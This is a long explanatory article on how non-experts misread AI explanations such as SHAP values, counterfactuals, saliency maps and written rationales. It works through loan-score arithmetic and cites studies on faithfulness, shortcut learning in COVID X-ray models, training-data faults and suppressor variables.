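# How non-experts misread AI explanations, and why the intended reader matters for safe decision support

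## What an AI explanation says and who reads it

AI decision support is software in which a model gives advice and a person makes the decision. The model may estimate how likely a borrower is to default, or mark a suspicious area on an X-ray. A loan officer or radiologist then follows, adjusts or overrules the advice. The Bavarian research institute bidt reports in *What is explainable artificial intelligence?* that such systems are used in finance, justice and medicine.

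Most of these models are statistical. They learn patterns from past cases, and the larger ones combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow from start to finish. Developers therefore often attach an explanation, which can be anything the system shows a person as the reason for its output. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice back to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that had an explanation component. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021), many current methods began as tools for developers to inspect their own models. The same output can now reach a doctor or a rejected loan applicant. Whoever receives an explanation is its reader, and what they conclude depends on what it contains and what they already know.

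### Which question each kind answers

People who ask for an explanation want different things. Liao and Varshney describe interviews with 20 designers that yielded more than 50 questions users ask about AI systems, in nine groups. *Questioning the AI* (2020) matched such questions to the methods that can answer them. The common kinds of explanation divide up roughly like this:

| Kind of explanation | What the reader sees | Question it answers |
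|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Each input with its share of the credit for the output | Why did this case get this output? |
| Counterfactual explanation | A small change to the inputs that would have changed the output | What would have had to be different? |
| ICE curve (individual conditional expectation) | A line that traces the output for one case as one input varies | What if this input were higher or lower? |
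| Saliency map | An overlay that marks regions of an image | Which parts of the image influenced the output? |
| Written rationale | Reasons in ordinary language, usually from a language model | Why, in words? |

This table leaves out some of the most common questions, such as how often the system is wrong and what data it learned from. Liao and Varshney's list includes both, but a reader cannot answer either one from a feature attribution.

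### A loan score worked by hand

Suppose a lender computes a score for each applicant:

score = 40 + 2 × years employed − 3 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone with 39 points or more. An applicant with 4 years in work and 5 missed payments scores 40 + 8 − 15 = 33 points, so the lender turns her down.

A feature attribution explains the applicant's score of 33 by comparing her with a set of cases called the reference sample. Suppose the people in that sample average 6 years of employment and 2 missed payments, so their average score is 40 + 12 − 6 = 46. The applicant's score is 13 points lower, and the attribution divides those 13 points between the two inputs. She has 2 fewer years of employment than average, at 2 points a year, which lowers her score by 4. She has 3 more missed payments than average, at 3 points each, which lowers it by 9. Subtracting both amounts from the average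 gives her score, 46 − 4 − 9 = 33.

For any linear model with independent inputs, the contribution of input *j* is

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mathrm{E}[x_j])$$

where *w* is the weight of the input in the model, *x* is the applicant's value and E[*x*] is the average value in the reference sample. "Independent" means that a person's years in work carry no information about her missed payments. Both contributions are distances from an average, so a different reference sample would change them without any change in the applicant or the model.

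Most models in use are not linear, and there the effect of one input can depend on another. SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, handles this with an idea from game theory, the Shapley value, which was devised to divide a joint payoff among players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

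*F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out input *i*, and the bars denote the number of members in a set. The term *v*(*S*) is the expected score when only the applicant's values for the inputs in *S* are known. The formula amounts to revealing the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much the expected score changes when input *i* is revealed, and averaging that change over every possible order. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

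With the lender's formula, the order makes no difference. The years account for −4 whether they are revealed first, when the expected score drops from 46 to 42, or second, when it drops from 37 to 33.

Suppose the lender also deducts 6 points from anyone who has both fewer than 5 years in work and more than 3 missed payments. To keep the arithmetic short, the reference sample is one person with 6 years in work and 2 missed payments. The applicant's score falls to 27. If her years in work are counted first, they lower the score by 4 points and the missed payments lower it by 15. If the missed payments are counted first, they take off 9 points and the years take off 10. The averages are −7 for the years and −12 for the missed payments, so each includes half of a penalty that neither input would have triggered alone. A reader who sees "years employed: −7" cannot tell that 3 of those points depend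 on the applicant's payment record.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only this division has three properties together. The contributions add up to the model's actual output. An absent input gets a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that an input's effect increases or stays the same regardless of the other inputs, its contribution does not shrink. The proof determines how to split the difference once *v* is fixed, but not which reference sample to use. Even 20 inputs have more than a million subsets, so SHAP software usually approximates the contributions, often by treating the inputs as independent when they are not.

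The applicant wants the loan and may not care about any of this. A counterfactual explanation is more directly relevant to her goal: with 3 missed payments instead of 5, and everything else the same, she would have scored 39 and the lender would have approved her. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to help people subject to automated decisions understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. Under their definition, the explanation gives the values that led to the score and other values that would have produced a different score if all remaining variables stayed constant. Ideally, the change is as small as possible.

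What counts as a "small" change is a matter of choice. Seven years of employment instead of 4 would also have brought the applicant to exactly 39 points, and 6 years with 4 missed payments would have brought her to 40. Which of these changes is smallest depends on how one weighs a year of employment against a missed payment, and Wachter and colleagues leave that measure open. They suggest that several different counterfactuals may serve a person better than the single closest one, and that it matters whether she can change the variable at all. The applicant cannot, for example, undo a payment she has already missed.

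An ICE curve shows how the same model's score for one applicant changes as one input varies. If the applicant's missed payments stay at 5 while her years of employment increase from 0, the curve is a straight line that starts at 25, rises 2 points a year and reaches the approval mark at 7 years. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) devised these plots in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* because the older partial dependence plot draws only the average of all such lines. In one of their simulations, with 1,000 artificial cases, raising an input increased the outcome for about half of the cases and decreased it for the rest. The average line was nearly flat, as if the input hardly mattered, but the individual curves showed both trends.

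That contrast also marks the difference between a local explanation, which concerns one output, and a global explanation, which concerns the model's behaviour in general. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, also use loans as an example. A low income as the reason for one rejection is a local explanation, while a rule that everyone above a certain income gets a loan is a global one. The applicant's −4 and −9 are local, and the lender's formula is a complete global explanation because it is the whole model. No such complete explanation is available for a large neural network. Liao and Varshney explain that a common substitute is to train a small decision tree to imitate the large model and show people the tree.

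### Pictures and sentences

Images have no columns such as "years employed", so the attribution is shown on the picture itself. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) described an early way of doing this for neural networks that sort images into classes. The method uses gradients to measure how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would affect the network's score for one class, such as "dog", and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. Later methods work differently, for example by covering parts of the image and observing how the output changes, but the reader still gets a map of influential locations. A radiologist can see from a bright patch over a lung where the influential pixels are, but not what about them was influential, and she will probably fill in that part herself.

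A written rationale looks like the easiest kind of explanation to read, but it has the loosest connection to the model. In SHAP, a formula connects each number to the model's behaviour, while a sentence such as "the applicant's payment history raises concerns" may have no such connection. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe systems in which a separate component, trained on examples of written explanations, writes the reasons after the model has produced its output. Such a component can become very good at writing reasons that people find convincing, but nothing in its design guarantees that those reasons reflect how the model reached its output.

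### What an explanation leaves open

An explanation's scope is the set of conclusions it can support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) distinguish the information an explanation conveys from the information it leaves unspecified, and observe that readers often have trouble telling the two apart. Their example is a counterfactual explanation, which lists the inputs that would need to change for the decision to change but doesn't show how important those inputs were to the original decision.

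The loan applicant's two explanations are both exact, but the information in them barely overlaps. The attribution shows that, compared with the reference sample, her missed payments lowered her score more than her short employment did. It does not show what would get her approved. If she reads "years employed: −4" as a gap to close and waits until she has the average 6 years, she will score 37 and be rejected again. The counterfactual shows that 3 missed payments would have been few enough for approval, but not whether her employment counted at all.

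Both explanations describe only the model. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and report that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble telling the two apart. The lender's model subtracts 3 points for each missed payment because missed payments were associated with defaults in past data. Missed payments may themselves lead to default, or they may only be a sign of another problem, such as illness. The difference often does not matter for prediction, but it matters a great deal to an applicant who wants to become a safer borrower.

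### Three questions that readers merge

People who read advice with an explanation beside it tend to form a single impression of whether it makes sense. That impression mixes up three separate questions: whether the advice is right, whether the explanation is faithful (meaning that it accurately reflects what drove the model's output), and whether the reader has understood the explanation. The answer to any one of these can be no while the other two are yes.

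Take the advice first. Suppose a clerical error has put another customer's missed payments on the applicant's file. The attribution of −9 is faithful, since the model really did respond to those 5 missed payments, and the loan officer reads it correctly. The advice to reject is still wrong. (An alert officer might catch the error precisely because the explanation is faithful, but she would have to know something about the applicant that the model does not.)

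Faithfulness can also fail on its own. Martens and colleagues describe an explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use that input. The applicant might still be a poor risk, which would make the rejection correct, and she might understand the explanation perfectly. But if she spends the next three years in a job she dislikes in order to look stable, the explanation has harmed her.

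In the remaining case, only the understanding fails. The applicant sees the minus sign in "years employed: −4" and concludes that her time in the job counts against her. Every year actually adds 2 points, and the contribution is negative because she has fewer years than average. She has learned the opposite of the truth, even though the attribution is exact and the advice may be right. Xuan and colleagues built their experiment around failures of this general type. They showed 200 people explanations of simple, transparent models, so faithfulness was not in doubt. Participants still drew conclusions that the explanations did not contain.

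Researchers have distinguished these questions for some time, at least in theory. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu under which faithfulness concerns the model's decision process, not whether the explanation gives a correct argument for the task. The US standards institute, NIST (2021), has one principle for explanations that users can understand and another for explanations that correctly reflect how the system produced its output. Fresz and colleagues distinguish correctness from coherence, which is agreement with what people already believe.

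Coherence is the only property of an explanation that readers can check unaided, so they tend to rely on it in place of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning.

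An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the system reached its answer.

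There is some evidence that plausibility and faithfulness go together in language models. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used GPT-4o to grade the plausibility of written rationales on two sets of language tasks, then compared the grades with a measure of faithfulness. The two were positively correlated across models, and larger models tended to write better rationales. The paper urges caution because the sample was small, and the models tested date from 2024 or earlier. Even if the pattern holds across models, it doesn't show that a particular rationale a loan officer reads is faithful.

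Faithfulness also comes in degrees. The loan attribution is exact because the model is a sum of two terms, but for a complicated model, any explanation short enough to read is an approximation. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask instead whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of case.

### Two ways of being a non-expert

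Whether a reader can answer any of the three questions depends on what she knows, and the term "non-expert" doesn't specify what she lacks. Many readers lack both task expertise, which is skill in the decision itself, such as reading X-rays or judging loans, and AI knowledge, which is an understanding of how models and explanation methods work, but others lack only one.

A senior physician who has read X-rays for thirty years is well placed to judge whether the advice is right, and to notice when a saliency map highlights a part of the chest that has no bearing on the diagnosis. But she may know no more than her patient about the reference sample that a SHAP value is measured against. The engineer who built the system knows exactly what the map computes but lacks the training to interpret the X-ray.

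In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to placing people on one line from novice to expert. They separate knowledge of machine learning, knowledge of the field the data come from, and knowledge of the wider social setting. Within each, they distinguish textbook theory, practical skill with tools, and personal experience. They argue that job titles are no substitute for these distinctions, since a doctor and a patient can both count as "end users" of the same diagnostic system but need quite different explanations.

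The two kinds of knowledge overlap, though. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews in which medical practitioners asked for an introduction to AI but already knew from other clinical technology that a model's output would not be perfect. They could also devise test cases for it. The evidence on how much this kind of experience changes the way people use explanations is mixed enough to need separate discussion.

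Developers usually make an explanation for a particular group of readers, its target group, or at least they should. Suresh and colleagues found that many methods name no intended user and make most sense to the people who build models. In *Explainable AI. Explain for whom. What. And why* (2025), the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme instead starts with the intended reader, arguing that an explanation should show developers how to improve a system and consumers which factors influenced their credit decision. The same reader's needs also change over time. Liao and Varshney note that a doctor new to a risk model wants an overview of how it behaves, and later, with a patient in front of her, wants the reasons for that patient's score.

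Target-group fit is how well an explanation matches the knowledge, questions and decisions of the people who read it. The lender's −4 and −9 fit a developer who is checking whether the model weighs its inputs sensibly. They may fit a loan officer if somebody has told her about the reference sample. They fit the applicant poorly, and real systems have many more than two inputs. In an example from the 2025 preprint by Martens and colleagues, a rejected applicant receives a SHAP list of the 100 most important features, although an extra 200 dollars of income would have been enough for approval.

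## How training data shape the explanation

The lender's model learned its weight of 3 points per missed payment from past loans. If the records of those loans contain errors or odd patterns, the weights will reflect them, and a faithful attribution will pass them on to the applicant. Data can also affect an explanation without going through the model. The contributions of −4 and −9 depended on a reference sample that somebody had to choose, and other explanation methods shuffle or recombine past cases to see how the output changes. Cleaner loan records would improve the weights, but somebody would still have to choose the reference sample.

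### A true pattern and a dangerous rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a common measure of accuracy, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (The measure is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

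Another method was less accurate but learned readable rules, including the surprising rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without the treatment that had produced the pattern.

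The project's team decided not to use the neural networks on patients and used logistic regression instead. The regression model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the team could see its weight and correct it. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma too, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody could list.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They used a type of model that adds up one curve per input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original project had not recognised the last two effects as problems. The researchers suspect that these two groups of patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

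The model is the sum of its terms, so the curves are a faithful explanation of it. If a reader concludes from them that asthma protects people, the error comes from the data and from inferring cause from prediction, not from the explanation method. Whether the model is wrong depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the pneumonia model good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Insurers want to know how patients fare under the care they usually get, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know how that patient would fare without it. The records contain little about asthmatics who went without that care.

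### Hospital markers in place of disease

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published neural networks that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models of this type to find out what they had learned, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.

DeGrave and colleagues assembled a dataset of X-rays to match earlier work. All 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from a public collection of journal figures and web images, and all 112,120 without it came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the lettering style on the film, therefore separated the COVID-19 cases from the rest perfectly.

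The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Saliency maps suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges and, frequently, laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the image is the patient's left or right.

To test what the maps suggested, the researchers then swapped laterality markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose when an image received the kind of marker more common among positive cases. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top border of an image also raised the odds, which is consistent with technicians having positioned patients differently in the two data sources. On these points, the maps correctly showed what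 the models relied on, but the models had learned to use features that were not signs of disease.

Collecting both kinds of image from one region did not solve the problem, because models that DeGrave and colleagues trained on the Valencia images also did well on those images and badly elsewhere. Some shortcuts may even work at a new hospital. Neural networks could recognise a patient's sex on X-rays from either dataset, so if more men than women had COVID-19 everywhere, a model could use sex to predict the disease and still look accurate on outside data. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of disease.

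These models date from 2020, and few patients are likely to have been assessed with one. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reported that one of them, COVID-Net, was in several hospitals, perhaps only for research, and quoted DeGrave's view that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent".

### Wrong labels, missing values and rare cases

Clerical errors in the training data also shape explanations. Suppose the lender's staff recorded the wrong outcome for 10% of past loans, at random. If the true default rate is 10% for borrowers with few missed payments and 30% for those with many, the records will show 18% and 34%. The gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 16, so a model fitted to these records will give missed payments too little weight. A faithful attribution will then show a contribution that is too small, though the number will not look odd. Errors that cluster in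 one group of borrowers can do more damage, because the model's predictions will reflect them as if they were a real difference between the groups.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) shows that attributions may reveal little about wrong labels. Researchers flipped the labels on 10% of the training pictures for a network that tells birds from dogs. The network's attributions for the mislabelled pictures looked much like those for the same pictures from a network trained on the correct labels. Participants in the study rejected the mislabelled examples, but they relied on the labels rather than the attributions.

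Missing values are just as easy to overlook. The pneumonia dataset contained a 0 wherever staff had not taken a measurement or had assumed it was normal. Most patients had a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, and the model lowered its estimate of their risk as a result. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors tend not to order this test for patients who look healthy, so the 0 mostly reflected a doctor's impression. The model also treated a breathing rate of 0 as low risk, so someone who read the curve literally would conclude that not breathing is a good sign.

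The explanation also depends on how the lender fills in missing data. If the applicant's employment record were missing, her contribution for employment would reflect the value the lender entered rather than her actual history. Entering 0 years would give a contribution of 2 × (0 − 6) = −12. Entering the sample average of 6 years would give 0, which would suggest that employment had no bearing on her case.

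Missing values can also make explanations harder to reproduce. For *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, researchers trained 30 models on artificial data with 10 inputs, split into two groups of five that were strongly correlated. They checked whether the models agreed on which of two inputs from the same group was more important. With complete data, the ranking was unstable for 12 of the 20 possible pairs. When 10% of the values were missing at random, it was unstable for all 20.

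Rare outcomes had a similar effect. In a version of the experiment with slightly weaker correlations, 7 of the 20 pairs were unstable when both outcomes were equally common, 19 when one was three times as common as the other, and all 20 when it was five times as common. When the data contain few examples of an outcome, many models fit about equally well, and each can rely on different inputs. Deaths and defaults are usually rare; in the pneumonia data, about one patient in nine died.

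The result needs careful interpretation because strongly correlated inputs can substitute for each other, so their ranks swap more readily than most. Even with balanced outcomes, the order of the least stable pair was close to random. Imbalance made more pairs unstable but hardly affected the least stable one. Still, correlated inputs are common in real records, so a lender that retrains its model may give the same applicant a different main reason for the same rejection.

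Useless inputs can also affect the explanation. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025), which deals with large sets of biological measurements, found that many noise inputs could distort the SHAP ranking of inputs that otherwise predicted the outcome strongly. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added noise inputs to the data, retrained the models and measured what share of the total SHAP credit still went to the original inputs. The credit stayed mostly on the original inputs where a model was fairly certain, but a substantial part went to the noise where the model was most uncertain because it had seen too little relevant data.

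People who differ from most of the training data are likely to be among the uncertain cases, so both their predictions and their explanations may be worse. This is an inference, because the experiment sorted cases by the model's uncertainty and not by age, sex or ethnicity. The pneumonia model provides a small real example. Its predicted risk drops for patients over 100, but Caruana and colleagues doubt that the drop is real because the dataset has very few patients aged 95 or older. A reader who sees the curve without knowing this might conclude that pneumonia becomes less dangerous after age 100.

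### When some people get worse explanations

In *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) directly compared the quality of explanations between groups. Their system analyses short video clips of robot-assisted prostate surgery, rates the surgeon's skill with the needle as low or high, and highlights the frames that mattered for the rating. Two trained raters marked the moments in low-skill clips that showed the problem, such as repeated attempts to grasp the needle. The researchers scored how well the system's highlights matched the raters' marks. A perfect match scores 1, and random highlighting would score about 0.3, because the raters marked about 30% of a typical clip.

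At the University of Southern California, whose videos had trained the system, the explanations for needle handling scored about 0.54 when the patient's prostate was 49 ml or less and 0.47 when it was larger, so surgeons who operated on larger prostates got less reliable feedback. At a hospital in Germany, the explanations scored 0.63 for both groups. In Houston, they scored higher for larger prostates (0.63) than for smaller ones (0.58). When medical students practised on a gel replica of the bladder, the explanations were less reliable for male students.

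The 49 ml cutoff was the median at the California hospital, so the two groups were roughly equal in size, and a shortage of training videos with large prostates is probably not to blame. The explanations for needle handling were also worse overall at the California hospital than at the other two, whose videos were not used in training. Kiyasseh and colleagues suspect that California had more novices, whose technique varies more. If they are right, a group can be well represented in the data and still get poor explanations because its members differ so much. The study did not test that idea.

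"Reliable" in this study means that the highlights agree with human raters, which is a measure of coherence, not faithfulness. A system that rated surgeons by an irrelevant shortcut and highlighted that shortcut accurately would have scored badly. To improve agreement, the researchers trained the system on the raters' marks as well. For needle handling, this raised the overall score from 0.49 to 0.60 in California and from 0.55 to 0.62 in Houston, and it also helped the worse-off groups. It made little difference for needle driving, in which the surgeon pushes the needle through tissue. One version of this training adds a component that predicts which frames a human would mark. Its highlights may help a trainee improve, but they don't show what produced her rating.

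### The same applicant in a different crowd

Even with perfect records and a perfect model, the loan applicant's explanation depends on the people the lender compares her with. Suppose the lender switches to a reference sample that averages 3 years of employment and 6 missed payments, perhaps because it now uses recent rejections. The average score in this sample is 40 + 6 − 18 = 28. The applicant still has 4 years in work, 5 missed payments and 33 points, but her explanation changes completely:

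| | Sample averaging 6 years and 2 missed payments | Sample averaging 3 years and 6 missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the sample | 46 | 28 |
| Contribution of years employed | 2 × (4 − 6) = −4 | 2 × (4 − 3) = +2 |
| Contribution of missed payments | −3 × (5 − 2) = −9 | −3 × (5 − 6) = +3 |
| Applicant's score | 33 | 33 |
| Decision (39 needed) | Rejected | Rejected |

Both signs have flipped. The applicant would now receive a rejection with two reasons, both in her favour, though the arithmetic would be as exact as before.

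Switching the sample adds 2 × (6 − 3) = 6 points to every applicant's contribution for employment and 3 × (6 − 2) = 12 points to every applicant's contribution for missed payments. The differences between applicants therefore stay the same, but whether a contribution is positive or negative depends on the sample. A plus sign means that the applicant does better on that input than the average person in the sample, so she needs to know who is in the sample to interpret the sign.

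Her counterfactual explanation does not change, because it compares her score with the approval mark. She would still have reached 39 points with 3 missed payments. The ICE curve for her years of employment also stays the same.

A model that looks fully transparent can have a built-in reference sample. Caruana and colleagues shifted each curve in the pneumonia model so that its average over the training patients was zero. Most of those patients were aged 60 to 90, and the contribution of age did not rise above zero until about 70. A 65-year-old patient would therefore see his age shown as lowering his risk, even though the curve has been rising since 50. If they had centred the same curve on people under 50, his age would have been shown as raising his risk.

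Other methods use the data to create artificial test cases. Permutation importance shuffles the values of one input across cases and measures how much worse the predictions become. For example, it might give each applicant another applicant's years of employment. A partial dependence plot gives every case the same value for one input and averages the outputs. Both methods can create impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the explanation then depends partly on how the model handles them.

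In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0 and none had a rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal pulse as 0. A test patient with a normal pulse of 80 would therefore be unlike anyone in the training data.

### Inputs that only cancel noise

Some inputs improve a model's predictions without having any connection to what it predicts. Suppose the target *y* is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the model has two inputs:

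$$x_1 = y + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

Here *η* is random noise that averages zero and has nothing to do with *y*. Input 1 contains the signal, but the noise blurs it. Input 2 is the noise alone, so a model that used only input 2 would do no better than a coin toss. Together, though, the two inputs give a perfect answer:

$$x_1 - x_2 = y + \eta - \eta = y$$

The best model therefore has a weight of 1 for input 1 and −1 for input 2. If *y* is 1 and the noise is 3, input 1 is 4 and input 2 is 3. Both inputs average zero in the reference sample, so the formula from the loan example gives input 1 a contribution of 1 × (4 − 0) = 4 and input 2 a contribution of −1 × (3 − 0) = −3. The model uses input 2 only to remove the noise from input 1, and input 2 on its own is not evidence for or against a positive outcome. But a reader who sees the −3 would probably conclude that a high value of input 2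 is evidence against a positive outcome.

Statisticians call an input like this a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a more general case in which the two inputs share only part of their noise. The ratio of the two weights in the best model is then

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

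where *c* is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs and *s* is the standard deviation of the noise in each. The suppressor gets a weight of zero only if the noise is uncorrelated. With the variances that the paper uses for illustration, 0.8 and 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is about −1.01. The useless input then has slightly more weight than the one that contains all the information.

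Several of these researchers work at the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, Germany's national institute for measurement standards. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) list the methods that assign importance to suppressors, including SHAP, gradient-based saliency methods, permutation importance and counterfactual explanations. They conclude that popular methods cannot reliably answer the questions people ask about a model, its training data or a particular case.

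One of their examples is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure differs with age, so a good model uses the patient's age to determine whether her blood pressure is high for her age. An attribution will then assign some importance to age, and a patient could easily conclude that getting older puts her at risk.

This can mislead people who use explanations to check a model. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex cannot tell from that alone whether the model treats sex as a sign of ability or uses it to correct another input for an irrelevant difference between men and women. A doctor who sees an input with no medical connection to the disease may reject a model that works well. Haufe and colleagues add that simple models, including sums of curves like the one for pneumonia, have the same problem, because nobody can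 interpret the weights without knowing how the inputs are related.

SHAP is meant only to describe the model, and its attribution to age is faithful because the model uses the patient's age and would predict less accurately without it. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know which inputs the model depends on. But Haufe and colleagues argue that people want explanations for other purposes, such as checking a model against medical knowledge or finding something to treat, and that these only make sense if an "important" input has some statistical connection to the outcome. Their case is stronger when the reader is not an expert, because a patient who sees "age" next to a diagnosis will think about the disease rather than how the model calculates its predictions.

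It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier simulation study, found that SHAP and several other methods also failed to dismiss suppressors, but it calls the practical effect hard to estimate. Some methods avoid the error. One, called Pattern, measures how closely each input varies with the model's output. In the worked example, the output equals *y*, so its covariance is 1 with input 1 and 0 with input 2, as a reader would want. Extensions to more complex models exist, but they work only under particular conditions.

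### Who could notice the fault

The asthma rule came to light because somebody could read it, and this is a good argument for explanations. They may repeat the data's faults, but they also give people a chance to find them. A talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that nobody needs a medical background to question that rule. The team did need doctors to explain it, though, and other faults demand knowledge that few readers have:

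| Fault | Visible sign in the explanation | What a person must know to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers the risk | A direction that contradicts common sense | How hospitals treat patients with asthma |
| Hospital markers on X-rays | Highlights outside the lungs, across many images | Where the training images came from |
| Randomly wrong labels | Usually none | The true outcomes |
| Missing values stored as 0 | Impossible values, if the explanation shows values at all | How staff recorded the data |
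| Unsuitable reference sample | None | Who is in the sample |
| Suppressor variable | An input that seems irrelevant | How the inputs relate to each other and to the outcome |

Whether a person notices a flaw learned from training data depends heavily on how many cases they see. The asthma rule was a global explanation, which described the model's behavior across patients. A doctor looking at a single patient might see asthma as one small negative contribution among 46 inputs and not question it. Joseph Janizek, who co-wrote the COVID-19 study, similarly told the Allen School that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only across many. Even then, the usual tools can miss them. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) links predictions to regions of specific training images, and reports that this revealed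 shortcuts that conventional attributions missed.

A shortcut and a suppressor can also look identical in an explanation, because in both cases an input that seems irrelevant gets a large share of the credit. Removing the laterality markers would make an X-ray model safer, but removing age would make the blood pressure model worse. A developer can check the raw data for a difference, but a person who has only the explanation cannot. The markers are associated with COVID-19 in one collection and not in others, while a suppressor is not associated with the outcome in any collection.

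Practitioners seem to have reached a similar view. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 experts from German-speaking countries, recruited through the researchers' own networks. The experts had successfully used explanations to find errors in models and understand data better, but they saw little potential in explaining models to lay users. Medical training does not guarantee that explanations will help either, since clinicians in one experiment did not benefit from explanations showing that a model was biased.

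The loan applicant has less information than any of these people. She sees only one attribution, not the training data or the reference sample. But she knows her own history, so if the explanation cites another customer's missed payments, she can spot the mistake without knowing anything about AI or lending.

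## When the explanation misstates the model

The applicant can notice that another customer's missed payments are on her file only if the explanation shows what the model used. It may show something else, even when the data are correct. Developers often use a separate method to compute the explanation after the model has produced its output. If the model is complicated, this method gives a simplified account of it, which can be wrong.

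### A straight line through a step

LIME, a widely used method of this type, makes many slightly altered copies of a case and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, counting copies more heavily when they are more like the original. The reader sees the weights of this stand-in formula, not those of the model.

One version of the lender's model deducts 6 points from anyone with both fewer than 5 years in work and more than 3 missed payments. The applicant, with 4 years in work and 5 missed payments, scores 27. She would score 25 with 3 years in work, and 35 with 5 years, when the penalty no longer applies. The straight line that best fits these three scores rises by 5 points a year.

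But her fifth year of employment is worth 8 points and every other year is worth 2, so no year is worth 5. If she trusted the line, she would expect to gain the 12 points she needs in less than two and a half years, when it would actually take three. The line also depends on which altered copies the method includes. If the method included copies for each year from 2 to 6 and weighted them equally, the line would rise by 3.8 points a year, which is also wrong.

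### Two rankings for one applicant

Two methods can rank the same inputs differently even when both are exact. Suppose a second applicant has 1 year in work and 3 missed payments. Under the lender's original formula he also scores 33. SHAP compares him with the sample that averages 6 years and 2 missed payments, while the simplest form of LIME reports the slope for each input:

| | Years employed | Missed payments | Ranked first |
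|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP contribution | −10 | −3 | Years employed |
| LIME slope | +2 per year | −3 per payment | Missed payments |

The SHAP values show how far each input moved his score from the average, and the slopes show how much his score would change with one more year or one more missed payment. The two lists even differ in the sign they give employment. A person who sees only one of them, under the heading "main reasons", cannot tell that the other ranks the reasons differently.

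Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 had seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same output. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

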